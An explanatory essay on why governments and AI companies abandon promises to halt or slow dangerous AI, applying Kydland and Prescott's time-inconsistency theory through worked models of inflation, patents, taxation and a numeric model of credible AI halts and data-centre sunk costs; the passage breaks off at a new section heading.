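# Rules, Discretion and Broken Promises to Slow AI: Time Inconsistency Without Present Bias

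## What a time-inconsistent promise is

AI companies and governments have promised to halt or slow the development of artificial intelligence once it reaches a stated level of danger. At the AI Seoul Summit in 2024, for example, sixteen companies by the UK government's count, including OpenAI, xAI and Samsung Electronics, promised to set risk thresholds and "not to develop or deploy a model or system at all" if they could not keep the risk below them. Anthropic, the maker of the Claude models, had already made its own pledge to pause. It is puzzling that companies and governments have so often dropped such promises, including ones they seem to have meant.

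When someone drops a promise like this, most people suspect a lie, a weak will or a change in circumstances. *Rules Rather than Discretion* (Kydland and Prescott, 1977) offers a less familiar explanation. It showed that a government can have good reason to abandon its own best plan even when its aims are fixed and it understands what its policies do. The paper is about policy areas such as inflation, taxes and patents, but its terms apply to promises about AI with little change.

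### Plans, rules and discretion

A plan is a decision made today about what to do later. A promise is a plan that its maker announces to other people, who may then act on it. For example, investors may put in money, engineers may choose an employer, and a rival company may copy the policy. Reliance is whatever others do because they expect the maker to keep the promise. Economists call whoever makes the plan the "policymaker", which can be a company or a government.

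A policymaker with discretion chooses at each date whatever is best from then on, treating everything already done as fixed. Barro (1984), in *Rules versus Discretion*, recalls that the older case against discretion rested on doubts about policymakers' knowledge or motives, so there was no obvious reason to restrict a clever and well-meaning one. Barro also points out that under discretion a person promises only to do whatever best serves his objectives when the time comes, which is an easy promise to enforce.

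A rule is a policy that the policymaker sets in advance and cannot rewrite when the time to act comes. It requires commitment, which is an arrangement that makes breaking the promise either impossible or not worthwhile. As Stokey (2003) writes in *"Rules vs. Discretion" After Twenty-Five Years*, "Rules imply commitment, while discretion implies its absence." The stock example of the first kind of commitment is the ropes that held Odysseus to the mast while the sirens sang. Most commitments are of the second kind. A government that would like to cancel old patents has to change the law first, and a government that is thinking of defaulting on its debts has to consider that lenders will remember the default.

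Commitments of this kind vary in strength. Barro's example of a weak one is the American Gold Standard Act, which in 1933 failed to protect people who held gold or had written contracts in it. Writing down and publishing a policy is therefore not enough to make it a rule. A company still has discretion if its board can amend its safety policy, with few consequences, in the same week the policy would require a halt.

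A plan is time-inconsistent if it is best when made but its maker later prefers to abandon it, even though nothing unforeseen has happened. In a later chapter, Kydland and Prescott describe what amounts to a test. The planner solves the problem again some time after the start, taking as given the decisions people have already made. If the best course for the remaining dates differs from the original plan, the plan was time-inconsistent.

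"Time-inconsistent" describes a plan, not whether the policymaker carries it out. Policymakers can follow a time-inconsistent plan to the end if a strong commitment holds them to it, and they can also drop a consistent one. Calling a policy "consistent" doesn't mean it is good, either. In the 1977 paper, the consistent policy is the one that discretion produces, with each step the best available on its date. The paper's main finding is that this policy can serve the policymaker's own aims less well than the inconsistent plan would have if something had held the policymaker to it.

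### Conditions and news

A rule may contain conditions. For example, a company might promise to halt training if a model can guide a novice through making a biological weapon, and to resume once the safeguards pass an outside test. This is still a rule, because the company has decided in advance how its actions will depend on events. Kydland and Prescott treat uncertainty the same way in a footnote, where they say their argument still holds if each decision is a function of what people can observe by the time it is made. An escape clause is another such condition, written into a promise in advance, under which the maker need not keep the promise. Barro applies this idea to governments that left the gold standard in wartime. He thinks that leaving did not necessarily break the rules, and that the later return to gold at the old price probably helped to enforce them.

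News can therefore change what a policymaker does without making the plan inconsistent. Someone who plans to picnic if it is dry and go to the cinema if it rains is still following that plan if it rains and they go to the cinema. Crawford (2014), in *Now or Later*, makes the general point that new information may change a consistent planner's decisions, but does not change how the planner ranks whole plans that already cover what might happen.

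Real promises don't cover every event. Dropping a promise when something unforeseen happens is still not time inconsistency, provided that the maker would have willingly and openly written the exception into the promise at the start, had anyone thought of it. A dieter would not have written in an exception for cake, but any sensible version of the resolution would have included one for a doctor finding a dangerous loss of weight.

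Both classic analyses of time inconsistency exclude new information by design. In *Myopia and Inconsistency in Dynamic Utility Maximization* (1955), the economist Strotz asked whether a person who is free to reconsider a plan will stick to it even when all his expectations about his later wishes and means prove correct, and concluded that in general he will not. In its background paper for the 2004 economics prize, *Finn Kydland and Edward Prescott's Contribution to Dynamic Macroeconomics* (2004), the Royal Swedish Academy of Sciences likewise stresses that Kydland and Prescott's result does not come from policymakers reacting to unforeseen shocks.

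In practice the distinction is harder to make, because a policymaker who wants to break a promise has a reason to declare an emergency. Barro noted that outsiders can easily confuse a genuine contingency with cheating in monetary policy, and he concluded that a rule should allow exceptions only for a few well-defined events, such as major wars. The same problem arises with AI. A company that abandons a halt because its rivals have caught up may be right that they have, but this is new information only if the company did not expect it when it made the promise.

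### Why impatience is not enough

Saying that governments and companies care too little about the future explains their broken promises about AI less well than it seems to.

Discounting means giving a cost or benefit less weight the further in the future it is. With a constant discount rate, each extra year of delay reduces the value by the same proportion. Suppose a government will choose in 2030 between letting a powerful AI system go ahead, for an immediate gain of 100 (in arbitrary units), and holding it back for a gain of 150 a year later, when it is safer. The government makes its plan in 2028 and reconsiders it in 2030. The table gives the value of each option on both dates, for a very impatient government and for a fairly patient one.

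| Value lost per year of delay | Go ahead, seen from 2028 | Hold back, seen from 2028 | Go ahead, seen from 2030 | Hold back, seen from 2030 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 25 | 18.75 | 100 | 75 |
| 10% | 81 | 109.35 | 100 | 135 |

The impatient government prefers to go ahead on both dates and the patient one prefers to hold back on both, so neither changes its mind. As 2030 approaches, both options grow in value by the same factor, so each government's preference stays the same, however high its discount rate. Strotz proved that, for the kind of preferences he studied, people confirm their earlier plans if and only if their discount rate is constant. In his example, a plan made in 1956 survives if 1957 and 1958 have the same relative importance seen from 1957 as they did from 1956.

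A government that cares little about the future is impatient rather than time-inconsistent. It has no reason to plan a halt that requires sacrifice, and if it announces one anyway, it is bluffing. Impatience can explain why no government promises to slow AI, but not why one would sincerely make that promise and then break it.

But a constant discount rate rules out only the reversals that come from discounting. Kydland and Prescott say that myopia does not cause the failure they describe, since their policymaker considers the whole future at every date.

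### Two sources of reversal

A promise is time-inconsistent when its maker meant it, it was sensible at the time, and events went as expected, but the maker no longer wants to keep it. This can happen in two quite different ways.

One way a promise can become time-inconsistent is for preferences to shift as the date approaches. Strotz distinguished the calendar date of a pleasure from its distance from today. A man may look forward to champagne on 26 September because it is his birthday, and that reason is as good in March as in September. If he also gives the champagne more weight simply because it is close, that weight will rise as the day approaches, and he may abandon the plans he made in March. O'Donoghue and Rabin, in *Doing It Now or Later*, give an example with unpleasant work. Asked on 1 February, almost anyone would choose seven hours of it on 1 April over eight hours on 15 April.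 When 1 April comes, most people are apt to put it off and accept the extra hour. This pattern is called present bias. It means giving extra weight to costs and benefits that fall now, which the standard model captures with a single additional discount on everything later.

A postponed diet is an everyday example. In early December, a person decides that next summer's health matters more than January's dinners and resolves to start dieting after Christmas. In January, with dinner on the table and the health benefits still months away, the person prefers the dinner. This reversal requires no unexpected event and no other person. Crawford lists the resolution among remarks that one would never hear from a time-consistent planner.

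The other source of time inconsistency requires other people who respond to the promise. Mankiw (2006), in *Time Inconsistency*, gives the everyday example of a professor who announces that a course will end with an exam. Suppose that the professor wants the students to learn and dislikes marking, and that neither attitude changes during the term. In the first week, the exam seems worth marking because the prospect of it makes the students study. By the last week, they have studied. Holding the exam would no longer add to their learning, but the professor would still have to mark it, so the professor would rather cancel.

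Nobody's preferences change in this example, but the professor's situation does because the students acted on the announcement. In the first week, the prospect of an exam could still make them study, and by the last week they have already studied. Kydland and Prescott's argument has this structure, and in its full form it also covers students who foresee the temptation to cancel the exam and therefore don't study in the first place. The remedy Mankiw draws from the example is to remove the professor's discretion.

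The Royal Swedish Academy of Sciences separates the two literatures in much the same way. In the work that began with Strotz, the inconsistency comes from preferences that change over time. In Kydland and Prescott's work, it is "embedded in the constraints", meaning what the policymaker can still bring about at each date. The difference matters for any cure. The dieter values a dinner differently in December and in January, whereas the professor values learning and marking the same way all term and would still be tempted.

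### Three explanations and a question that separates them

A dropped promise to slow AI therefore has at least three possible explanations. It may be expectations-based inconsistency, like the exam, where others' reliance on the promise created a gain from breaking it. It may be present bias, like the diet, where the burden of halting looked acceptable from a distance but too great once it fell due. Or circumstances may have changed, in which case the plan was not time-inconsistent.

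The most useful test is whether the reversal would have happened if nobody had heard the promise. If the company had written its intention to halt in a sealed memo and told no one, a present-biased company would still back out when the halt fell due, and a company facing unexpected events would still change course. But if the professor announced no exam, students would not study more for it, and an exam that nobody expects is hardly worth planning, so the professor would have no good plan to go back on. If the reversal would have happened anyway, the remaining explanations are present bias and changed circumstances, which can be distinguished by asking whether something happened that the promise's maker had not expected.

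Kydland and Prescott's expectations-based explanation applies only if the promise influenced somebody, at least for a while. It isn't enough that other people are involved. Suppose that a company promises to halt in the hope that its rivals will do the same. If the rivals halt, and the company then notices how far ahead it could get by carrying on alone, the situation is the same as in the exam example. If the company gives up the promise because its rivals ignored it, the explanation doesn't apply, because a promise that everyone ignores leaves the company where the sealed memo would have left it.

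## Why a fully rational government abandons its own best plan

People affected by a policy decide what to do partly by forecasting what the government will do later. In 1977, Kydland and Prescott showed that a simple argument against binding governments with rules overlooks this. According to that argument, discretion is at least as good as any rule, because a government with discretion can follow a good rule voluntarily and still drop it if things turn out badly. Fischer (1988), in *Rules Versus Discretion in Monetary Policy*, notes that even Milton Friedman's well-known case for a fixed growth rate of money was vulnerable to this argument.

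Kydland and Prescott criticized the use of optimal control theory, the mathematics engineers use to steer rockets, in economic planning. At each moment the controller picks the best action given where the rocket is now, assuming it will choose later actions the same way. This works because the rocket's position today depends on what the controller has already done, not on what it will do tomorrow. But investors' and workers' decisions today depend on the policy they expect tomorrow. Kydland and Prescott therefore compared economic planning to a game in which the other players are rational and look ahead.

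### The two-period problem

Two periods are enough for the argument. In each period, the government sets a policy (p₁, then p₂) and the public makes a decision (x₁, then x₂). For example, p₂ could be next year's tax on profits and x₁ the number of factories that firms build this year. The government wants to maximize the social objective S(x₁, x₂, p₁, p₂). Everyone agrees on this objective, and it never changes.

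The public's decisions depend on policy in the following way:

x₁ = X₁(p₁, p₂)

x₂ = X₂(x₁, p₁, p₂)

p₂ appears in the formula for x₁ because firms build their factories based on a forecast of next year's tax. In this simple version, the forecast is always correct.

Suppose first that the government has discretion, so it chooses p₂ when period 2 arrives. By then p₁ and x₁ are in the past. The government adjusts p₂ until a further small change would no longer increase S:

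dS/dp₂ + dS/dx₂ · dX₂/dp₂ = 0 (discretion)

Each fraction measures how much the top quantity changes when the bottom one rises slightly. So dS/dp₂ is the policy's direct effect on the social objective, and the product after it is the policy's indirect effect through the public's decisions in period 2.

Now suppose that the government has to fix p₂ in period 1 and cannot change it afterwards. Its choice now affects x₁ as well, so the condition gains a term:

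dS/dp₂ + dS/dx₂ · dX₂/dp₂ + dX₁/dp₂ · [dS/dx₁ + dS/dx₂ · dX₂/dx₁] = 0 (commitment)

In the added term, dX₁/dp₂ is how much people change their early decisions when they expect a different policy later. The bracket is how much society gains from that change, both directly and through its effect on x₂. Their product is the value of the later policy as an incentive. A government with discretion leaves this value out because people have already chosen x₁ by period 2.

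This is enough to make the plan time-inconsistent. At the best committed policy, the sum is zero. If the added term is positive, the rest must be negative, so a government free to choose again in period 2 could increase S by lowering p₂. If the added term is negative, it could increase S by raising p₂. Either way, it would want to change its own best plan even though nothing unexpected has happened.

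People who can forecast this will change x₁ accordingly, and the result is worse than if the government had committed itself, because a committed government can choose any policy and have people expect it, including the one it would have ended up with under discretion. It would choose a different policy only if that policy were better.

The added term is zero in two situations. In the first, early decisions don't respond to the later policy, so dX₁/dp₂ is zero, as with the rocket and the sealed memo that nobody reads. In the second, early decisions do respond, but a small change in x₁ makes no difference to society, so the bracket is zero. This would be true if firms were already building the number of factories that is best for everyone. Kydland and Prescott show that discretion produces the best policy only in these two situations.

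### Patents, flood plains and tax credits

Patents are the easiest of the paper's examples to quantify. Once an invention exists, it is efficient to let everyone copy it, because a patent keeps its price high and limits its use. But if inventors expect no patents, they have less reason to invent.

Suppose the government can set the strength of patent protection, p, anywhere from 0 to 1. In this made-up example, inventors produce 100p inventions, each worth 1 to society if anyone may copy it, but only 1 − p if a patent protects it. Ignoring the cost of inventing, the total value with patents is 100p(1 − p). This is highest when p is a half, which gives 50 inventions worth a half each, or 25 in total.

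Once those 50 inventions exist, the government can double their value to 50 by cancelling the patents. In advance, the loss and the benefit from raising p slightly were equal. A higher p restricted the use of inventions, which lost 50 per unit of p, but it also led to new inventions worth 50 per unit of p. That benefit is the added term in the commitment condition. After the inventors have finished, only the loss remains, so the government wants to cut p to zero. If the inventors expect this, they invent nothing and society gets nothing.

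Kydland and Prescott observe that hardly anyone would seriously propose deciding patent policy this way. Economists compare rules for how long a patent should last, weighing the incentive to invent against what consumers lose to monopoly. Kydland and Prescott argue that economists should treat inflation and taxes the same way.

In the flood plain example, it would be best if nobody built houses on the plain, because protecting them would require expensive dams and levees. The government would like to commit itself to never building these, because then people wouldn't live there and it would never have to refuse anybody help. But once the houses are there, building the dams is better than letting the houses flood. Anyone thinking of moving in can work this out, so people build the houses, and then the US Army Corps of Engineers builds the dams.

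If the government announced that it wouldn't build dams, no one would believe it. Each builder also expects others to build, which matters because the government might not build a dam for a single house. Kydland and Prescott add that all this happens only if no law forbids building on the plain. Unlike a promise about dams, such a law controls x₁ directly, so the government never has to choose between dams and flooded houses.

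The paper's most detailed example is the investment tax credit, which lets firms subtract part of the cost of an investment from their taxes. How a firm responds to a credit depends on what it expects the credit to be later. If it expects a more generous one next year, it has a reason to wait. In the simplest version of the problem, a government promises a tax cut to firms that invest and then withdraws it once they have invested.

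Kydland and Prescott simulated a less obvious version of the problem, in which new plant takes two periods to become productive and the government uses an investment tax credit to steady the economy. The government estimates how firms invest, assumes they will keep investing the same way, and calculates the best policy. But firms adapt to the new policy, which makes the estimates wrong, so the government has to estimate and calculate again.

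This process usually settled on a consistent policy, the kind that discretion produces. In every such case, a simple rule worked better, typically by a large margin. In one run, the economy did better for the first two rounds and then deteriorated after the third. It ended clearly worse off than if the government had never varied the credit. The difference was roughly equivalent to missing its targets by an average of 10 percent. In another run, the process never settled, and the economy swung more widely with every round.

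These runs are only simulations, and the paper describes its models as far from a tested theory of economic fluctuations. The simulations show that discretion can do serious damage, but they don't measure how much it has done in any real economy.

The argument also applies to companies. Kydland and Prescott say that exactly the same paradox arises for a dominant firm that takes its rivals' reactions into account. The Royal Swedish Academy of Sciences gives the related case of a company that is the only seller of a long-lasting product. The company wants customers to believe the price will stay high, so that the keenest buy immediately. Once they have bought, it can earn more by cutting the price for everybody else. But customers who expect the cut will wait for it, so the company ends up competing with its own future prices.

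### Taxing savings and printing money

The best-known example outside the 1977 paper is a tax on capital. *Dynamic inconsistency, cooperation and the benevolent dissembling government* (Fischer, 1980) developed it from an idea of Prescott's. The Royal Swedish Academy of Sciences presents a simplified version in which identical consumers save in one period and work in the next. The government must raise a fixed sum by taxing their savings and wages, and it wants what is best for them.

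If the government sets both tax rates before people save, a tax on savings discourages saving and a tax on wages discourages work. It therefore taxes both, with the higher rate on whichever responds less. But if it sets the rates after people have saved, the savings already exist, so taxing them no longer discourages anything, while taxing wages still discourages work. A government that cares about these consumers will therefore take all their savings before it taxes their wages.

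The consumers expect this and save nothing. The government then has to raise the whole sum from wages, at a higher rate than it would have needed if it could have committed to its plan. Everybody is worse off, including the government, whose only aim was to make the consumers better off.

The version above assumes that the government needs so much revenue that it always has to tax wages as well as capital. In Fischer's own model, outlined in the UC Davis lecture notes *Dynamic (Time) Inconsistency*, a government that can't commit in advance doesn't tax wages and raises all its revenue from capital, at a rate that depends on how much people have saved. In both versions, the government is tempted to tax existing capital because the tax can't change how much people have already saved.

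Money can be taxed in much the same way. Inflation reduces what cash can buy, so it acts as a tax on everybody who holds cash. In *On the Time Consistency of Optimal Policy in a Monetary Economy*, Calvo (1978) proved that if every tax distorts people's behaviour and people have perfect foresight, the government's best monetary policy must be time-inconsistent. Once people have decided how much cash to hold, the government can collect revenue from them by printing money, without discouraging anything. According to the Royal Swedish Academy of Sciences, Calvo did not work out what happens when the government has discretion and the public knows it.

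### The inflation example in numbers

The 1977 paper works this out for inflation and unemployment. Suppose employers and workers agree on wages in advance, based on the inflation they expect. If prices then rise faster than expected, labour becomes cheaper in real terms, and employers hire more people. Expected inflation has no such effect, because wages already allow for it.

A version by Barro and Gordon (1983), in *Rules, Discretion and Reputation in a Model of Monetary Policy*, reduces the problem to one formula:

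Loss = ½aπ² − b(π − expected π)

Here π is the inflation rate, a measures how harmful inflation is, and b measures how much society gains from each point of unexpected inflation. The government wants to minimize the loss, and a negative loss is a gain. In the original, b varies at random from one period to the next, but a constant is enough here. Let a be 1 and b be 2.

People form their expectations first, and the government then chooses the inflation rate. The table shows four combinations.

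| Expected inflation | Actual inflation | Harm from inflation | Gain from surprise | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 (the government keeps a promise of zero) | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 0 | 2 (the government breaks it) | 2 | 4 | −2 |
| 2 | 2 (discretion) | 2 | 0 | 2 |
| 2 | 0 (zero inflation that nobody expected) | 0 | −4 | 4 |

If the government promises zero inflation and everybody believes it, a little inflation would do almost no harm, and each point would bring a gain of 2. The harm from one more point grows as inflation rises, and it equals the gain when inflation reaches 2. The government therefore does best by choosing inflation of 2, which lowers its loss from 0 to −2. Barro and Gordon call this reduction in loss the temptation to renege.

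The government's best choice is b/a, which is 2, whatever people expect, because it can no longer affect expected inflation when it chooses. Anyone who knows the government's aims can work this out, so people expect inflation of 2 and agree on wages that allow for it. The government then chooses 2, and the loss is 2. Unemployment is the same as it would have been with no inflation.

Once people expect inflation of 2, delivering it is the least bad thing the government can do. The last row of the table shows what would happen if it delivered zero instead. Wages would turn out too high, unemployment would rise, and the loss would be 4.

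Here, the added term from the two-period problem is the effect of expected inflation. Each point of inflation that people expect adds 2 to the loss because it reduces the surprise. A committed government has to count this effect because people will expect whatever inflation its rule sets. One more point of inflation then brings a gain of 2 and an equal loss from higher expectations, which leaves only the harm from inflation itself, so the government chooses zero. A government with discretion counts the gain but not the effect on expectations.

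Under discretion, a government that cares more about unemployment ends up with higher inflation and no more jobs. If b is 4 instead of 2, inflation rises to 4 and the loss rises to 8, while unemployment stays the same. The Royal Swedish Academy of Sciences draws the same conclusion from a similar formula.

Barro and Gordon also show how large a temptation can be in practice. The US government owed about $1 trillion in 1981, and inflation reduces the real value of such debt. They calculated that one percentage point of unexpected inflation would be worth about $10 billion to the government, about as much as it earned from creating money in a year.

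The value of a, which sets the cost of inflation, is harder to determine. Barro and Gordon concede that economists have no very convincing account of why inflation is as costly as the public thinks it is. The value affects how much inflation the model predicts, but not how the outcomes rank. As long as a and b are both positive, a successful surprise is better than a kept promise, which is better than discretion.

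### What the argument does not assume

The argument does not assume that the government is short-sighted. In the inflation example, how much the government cares about the future makes no difference to the result, because its choice today has no effect on later periods. (This changes if people judge the government by its record.)

The argument also does not assume that the government and its citizens want different things. Stokey describes a society of households with the same tastes and opportunities, and a government that wants only to make them better off. Bad outcomes can still occur there, even though better ones seem almost within reach. Kydland and Prescott (1980) likewise say in *A Competitive Theory of Fluctuations* that the problem remains even if the government's objective is the welfare of the representative individual.

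Even if everybody wants the same thing, people may not do what is best for society. According to Stokey, the problem arises only if people's expectations about policy affect what they do now, and what they do affects others in ways they don't take into account. These conditions match the two parts of the added term, dX₁/dp₂ and the bracket.

If every household saved more, for example, the government could get by with lower tax rates. But one household's savings hardly change the government's revenue, so no household saves for this reason, though each would like the others to save more. They would all be better off if the government could trick them into saving more, so even a benevolent government is tempted to mislead them. In a footnote, Stokey admits that the harmony is therefore partly an illusion. Although the households are in the same position, they are not a team working for a single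 shared result.

The argument doesn't require anybody to make a mistake either. The government knows exactly what its policies do, and people forecast those policies correctly. Tesfatsion (1986), in *Time Inconsistency of Benevolent Government Economies*, remarks that inconsistency would be unsurprising in an economy with unforeseen disturbances, changing preferences or miscalculated policies. The examples that economists had produced by then, including Fischer's and Calvo's, were surprising because they had none of these.

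The argument shows only that good intentions and good information are not enough to prevent a bad outcome. It doesn't imply that real governments are benevolent and competent, and Stokey suspects that many of the biggest policy blunders come from incompetence or pressure from special interests rather than time inconsistency. To show that time inconsistency caused a particular failure, one would have to identify what tempted the government to abandon its plan and whose expectations mattered.

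### What it does assume

The argument holds only if people look ahead. If they formed their expectations mechanically, say by assuming that inflation will be the same as last year, the government could treat those expectations like the position of a rocket, and control theory would work. Kydland and Prescott thought this implausible, because a new administration with different priorities can change people's expectations immediately. People don't have to forecast perfectly, as long as they have some idea of how policy will respond to circumstances, for example that the government will cut taxes in a recession.

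The policymaker must also be unable to commit, and real governments often have some ability to do so. Fischer points out that governments are always tempted to tax capital and government debt by surprise, yet they rarely do so openly. The law protects property, and most people understand that an economy needs this protection.

Fischer also gave counterexamples from monetary policy. The central banks of Germany, Japan and Switzerland had discretion and still kept inflation low. After the Napoleonic Wars, the American Civil War and the First World War, Britain and the United States even pushed prices down to return to their old gold parities. A theory that predicted high inflation wherever policymakers have discretion would be wrong about all of these cases. The 1977 argument is better read as a claim about what policymakers will want to do, and what will happen if nothing stops them. The argument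 alone doesn't establish whether anything will stop them, though repeated dealings with the same public might.

The third assumption is that the policymaker's tools are limited. In the capital example, the problem would disappear if the government could impose a lump-sum tax, which charges every person a fixed sum regardless of what they earn or save. Nobody can avoid such a tax by saving or working less, so the government would have no reason to seize savings to avoid taxing wages. In the inflation example, a surprise brings a gain only because distortions such as income tax or unemployment benefits keep employment below the level best for society. If the government could remove these distortions at no cost, b would be zero, and discretion would lead to zero inflation.

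If a government can achieve the best physically possible outcome with a policy that people foresee, it will carry out its plan, because no surprise could improve on it. For the government to be tempted to abandon the plan, there must be a better outcome that it can reach only by doing what people did not expect. Whether this happens does not depend only on whether the government has to use distorting taxes. Tesfatsion studied a wide class of economies and found that relying on tools that don't distort behaviour is neither necessary nor sufficient for consistency, although it is sufficient in Fischer's model.

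### Why this is not weakness of will

Kydland and Prescott argued in 1977 that policymakers should not have discretion, because nothing induces later policymakers to consider how their policy, through expectations, affects what people do now. They write that the reason is not that policymakers are "stupid or evil", and that it is hard to fault a policymaker who does what is best at every date. Their argument is nearly the opposite of the view people sometimes take from the paper, that governments are weak-willed and give in after making good resolutions.

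A computer, which has no urges to resist, could replace the government in the inflation example without changing the result. If it were programmed to minimise the loss each year, after wages had been agreed, it would choose inflation of 2 every time.

More determination wouldn't necessarily help either. Caring more strongly about the goal can make the outcome worse, as in the example with b at 4. Being determined to keep promises even when there is more to gain by breaking them would help, but that is a form of commitment, and it would affect people's expectations only if they knew about it in advance.

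The clearest difference from weakness of will is that the government already wants to break its promise when it makes it, provided people believe it. A dieter in December does not want to overeat in January, and would be glad to find the cupboard locked even if nobody else knew about the diet. A government promising zero inflation knows from the start that the best outcome would be for everyone to believe the promise and for the government then to break it. Its ranking of the outcomes is the same before and after people act, and it wants to bind itself only because people would otherwise foresee that it will break the promise.

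## The argument applied to a promise to slow AI

A government that promises to halt dangerous AI is in much the same position as one that promises never to build dams on a flood plain. Each makes its promise to influence what other people do, and if they do the wrong thing anyway, it would rather not keep the promise. A small model shows when this undermines the promise. Its numbers are illustrative and have no particular unit.

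### A promised halt in numbers

The government promises to halt any advanced AI model that lacks safeguards. A developer then decides whether to pay 2 for safeguards, such as protection against theft and misuse. Finally, the government sees what the developer has done and either permits or halts the model.

A permitted model is worth 10 to society, including 5 that the developer earns, before counting any harm. The expected harm (the size of the possible harm times its probability) is 1 with safeguards and H without them. An H of 7 could mean a 1 percent chance of a disaster that does 700 in harm. A halted model brings neither benefit nor harm. The government wants what is best for society, and nobody discounts the future. The table shows the four possible outcomes when H is 7.

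| Developer | Government | Society gets | Developer gets |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pays for safeguards | Permits | 10 − 1 − 2 = 7 | 5 − 2 = 3 |
| Pays for safeguards | Halts | −2 | −2 |
| Skips safeguards | Permits | 10 − 7 = 3 | 5 |
| Skips safeguards | Halts | 0 | 0 |

If the promise is a binding rule, the developer earns 3 with safeguards and nothing without them, so it pays for them. The government then permits the model without ever having to halt anything, and society gets 7.

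With discretion, the government decides after the developer has acted. If the developer has skipped the safeguards, permitting the model gives society 3 and halting it gives 0, so the government permits it. The developer can work this out in advance. It earns 5 by skipping the safeguards and 3 by paying for them, so it skips them, and society gets 3 instead of 7.

Some models of AI regulation leave out this last step. In *The Backfiring Effect of Weak AI Safety Regulation*, Laufer, Kleinberg and Heidari (2025) model a regulator that first sets minimum safety standards with strict penalties, which companies then take as given. They find that well-chosen standards can benefit every company that has to meet them, because the standards commit each company to a level of safety it could not otherwise promise the others. That result depends on the regulator enforcing the standards. In the halt model,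 the developer doubts that the regulator will enforce the rule, and it also has a reason to hope for a weak regulator, since a binding rule lowers its payoff by 2.

The promise of a halt differs from the promise of patents in one respect. When inventors rely on a promise of patents, their inventions give the government a reason to break it. A developer that relies on the promise of a halt pays for safeguards, which leaves the government no reason to break it. The government is tempted to break the promise only if the developer did not believe it and so did not pay for safeguards.

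This affects how to apply the sealed-memo test. The government would permit an unsafeguarded model whether the developer had ignored the promise or never heard it. But a government with H at 7 would have had no reason to plan a halt in secret, because a secret plan would not have made anybody install safeguards and carrying it out would have lost 3. The plan was useful only because the developer might respond to hearing it, so the inconsistency is still the expectations-based kind.

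There would be little point in announcing the halt if everyone could see that the government would give way, but real developers are less certain. If a developer thinks there is a chance q that the government will keep its word, skipping the safeguards earns it 5 × (1 − q) on average, while paying for them earns it a sure 3. The developer will pay for the safeguards if q is above 40 percent, so the promise can work even if the developer thinks the government will probably break it. If the developer stood to earn 20 instead of 5 and the safeguards still cost 2, any chance of a halt above 10 percent would be enough, because the developer would have more to lose.

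### When a halt is credible

Under a binding rule, society gets 7 however large H is, because the developer installs the safeguards. If the government makes no promise and permits the model, society gets 10 − H. The promise is therefore worth making only if H is greater than 3, because otherwise the safeguards cost at least as much as the harm they prevent.

When the time comes to act, the government compares 10 − H with the 0 it would get from a halt. If H is below 10, it permits the unsafeguarded model, so the promise is not credible. If H is above 10, the government would want to halt the model even if it had never promised to. The developer knows this and pays for the safeguards, so the promise is self-enforcing.

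| H | Society's result with a binding rule | Society's result with discretion | Loss from having no commitment |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 7 | 8 | None; the rule would do harm |
| 5 | 7 | 5 | 2 |
| 7 | 7 | 3 | 4 |
| 9 | 7 | 1 | 6 |
| 12 | 7 | 7 | 0 |

Time inconsistency is therefore a problem when the danger is moderate, with H between 3 and 10 in this example, and it is worst near the top of that range. A model with an H of 9 leaves society with 1, while one with an H of 12 leaves it with 7, because only the second is dangerous enough for the threat of a halt to work.

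The developer also has to know how dangerous the government thinks the model is. If the government puts H at 12 but the developer thinks the government puts it at 7, the developer will skip the safeguards, the government will halt the model, and both will be worse off. A government willing to halt a model would benefit from saying so early and publishing its reasons.

The upper limit of the range is what an unsafeguarded model is worth before counting harm. If AI becomes more useful and a model is worth 30 instead of 10, the promise is not credible until H reaches 30. A promise that was credible when the government made it can stop being credible as the technology improves, unless the danger grows at least as fast as the benefit. *Technology Speed Limits* (2026), a formal study of how to regulate an advancing technology, also allows for the possibility that the regulator may lose the incentive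 to follow through as the level of technology rises.

### What data centres change

Halting no longer returns society to where it started once companies have built expensive data centres to train and run the model. Let K be the cost of halting at that stage. The government now compares 10 − H with −K and permits the unsafeguarded model whenever H is below 10 + K.

If K is 5, the promise is credible only if H is at least 15. Without the data centres, the government would halt a model with an H of 12, so the developer would pay for safeguards. With them, permitting the model leaves society with −2 and halting it leaves −5, so the government permits it and the developer skips the safeguards. Society is then worse off than if nobody had developed AI. Without K, the government could always halt the model and leave society at 0, so this could not happen.

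Before construction, halting the model would also save the cost of the data centres. Afterwards that money is spent, and the lost saving is part of K. The rest of K is damage that the halt itself would do, such as loan defaults and job losses. The government is not committing the sunk cost fallacy, because it does not go ahead out of regret over what companies have spent.

A developer may therefore gain by building early. With H at 12 and no data centres, it has to pay for safeguards and earns 3. If it can first push K above 2, it can skip the safeguards and earn 5, so it would be willing to spend up to 2 extra to build before the government decides. Companies also have ordinary commercial reasons to build early, so we can't tell from the speed of construction alone why they are doing it.

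Stanciuc (2026), in *Big Tech has now committed more than $3 trillion*, reports a Bloomberg count of the future spending to which Alphabet, Meta, Microsoft, Amazon and Oracle have committed. It includes $1.3 trillion in future leases, some of which run for 30 years, and $1.9 trillion in other orders. Alphabet's share alone is over $1 trillion, nearly eight times as much as a year earlier. The big technology companies had already spent more than $1 trillion by the end of July 2026, according to Morales (2026), in *Big tech spends more than $1 trillion on AI infrastructure*.

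K is not equal to either total. Some of the $3 trillion is for things other than data centres, and much of the rest is for buildings and equipment that don't exist yet, so a halt might still save part of the cost. Most importantly, a data centre can run other models, so a halt to one unsafeguarded model would waste far less than a halt to all AI development. K therefore depends heavily on how much the government has promised to stop.

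K could also be larger than the physical waste suggests if trouble at the companies spread to their lenders and suppliers. Stanciuc notes that the spending has pushed Alphabet and Meta into negative free cash flow, meaning more cash is going out than coming in. The totals show that K could be large and probably grew during 2026, but not whether it is large enough to change a government's decision.

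Governments would similarly like to promise never to rescue a failing bank, so that banks take fewer risks. Money and Banking's *Time Consistency*, an introduction to the subject, argues that no such promise can survive a crisis in which the alternative looks like financial collapse. Even a law against rescues would not help, because legislators could pass a new law, as the US Congress did during the 2008 financial crisis when it created a fund to rescue the banks. *Time Consistency* concludes that the only way to prevent a rescue is to make sure the alternative is not a disaster. In the halt model, this means keeping K small.

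*When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* (2025) asks whether the companies building the most advanced AI are becoming too big to fail in this sense. One condition is that the government considers the industry so important to the economy or national security that it would be willing, or forced, to prop it up. The paper discusses rescues after a catastrophe rather than permits before one, but a government with that view of the industry would also see a halt as harmful.

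### Promises that governments break by tightening

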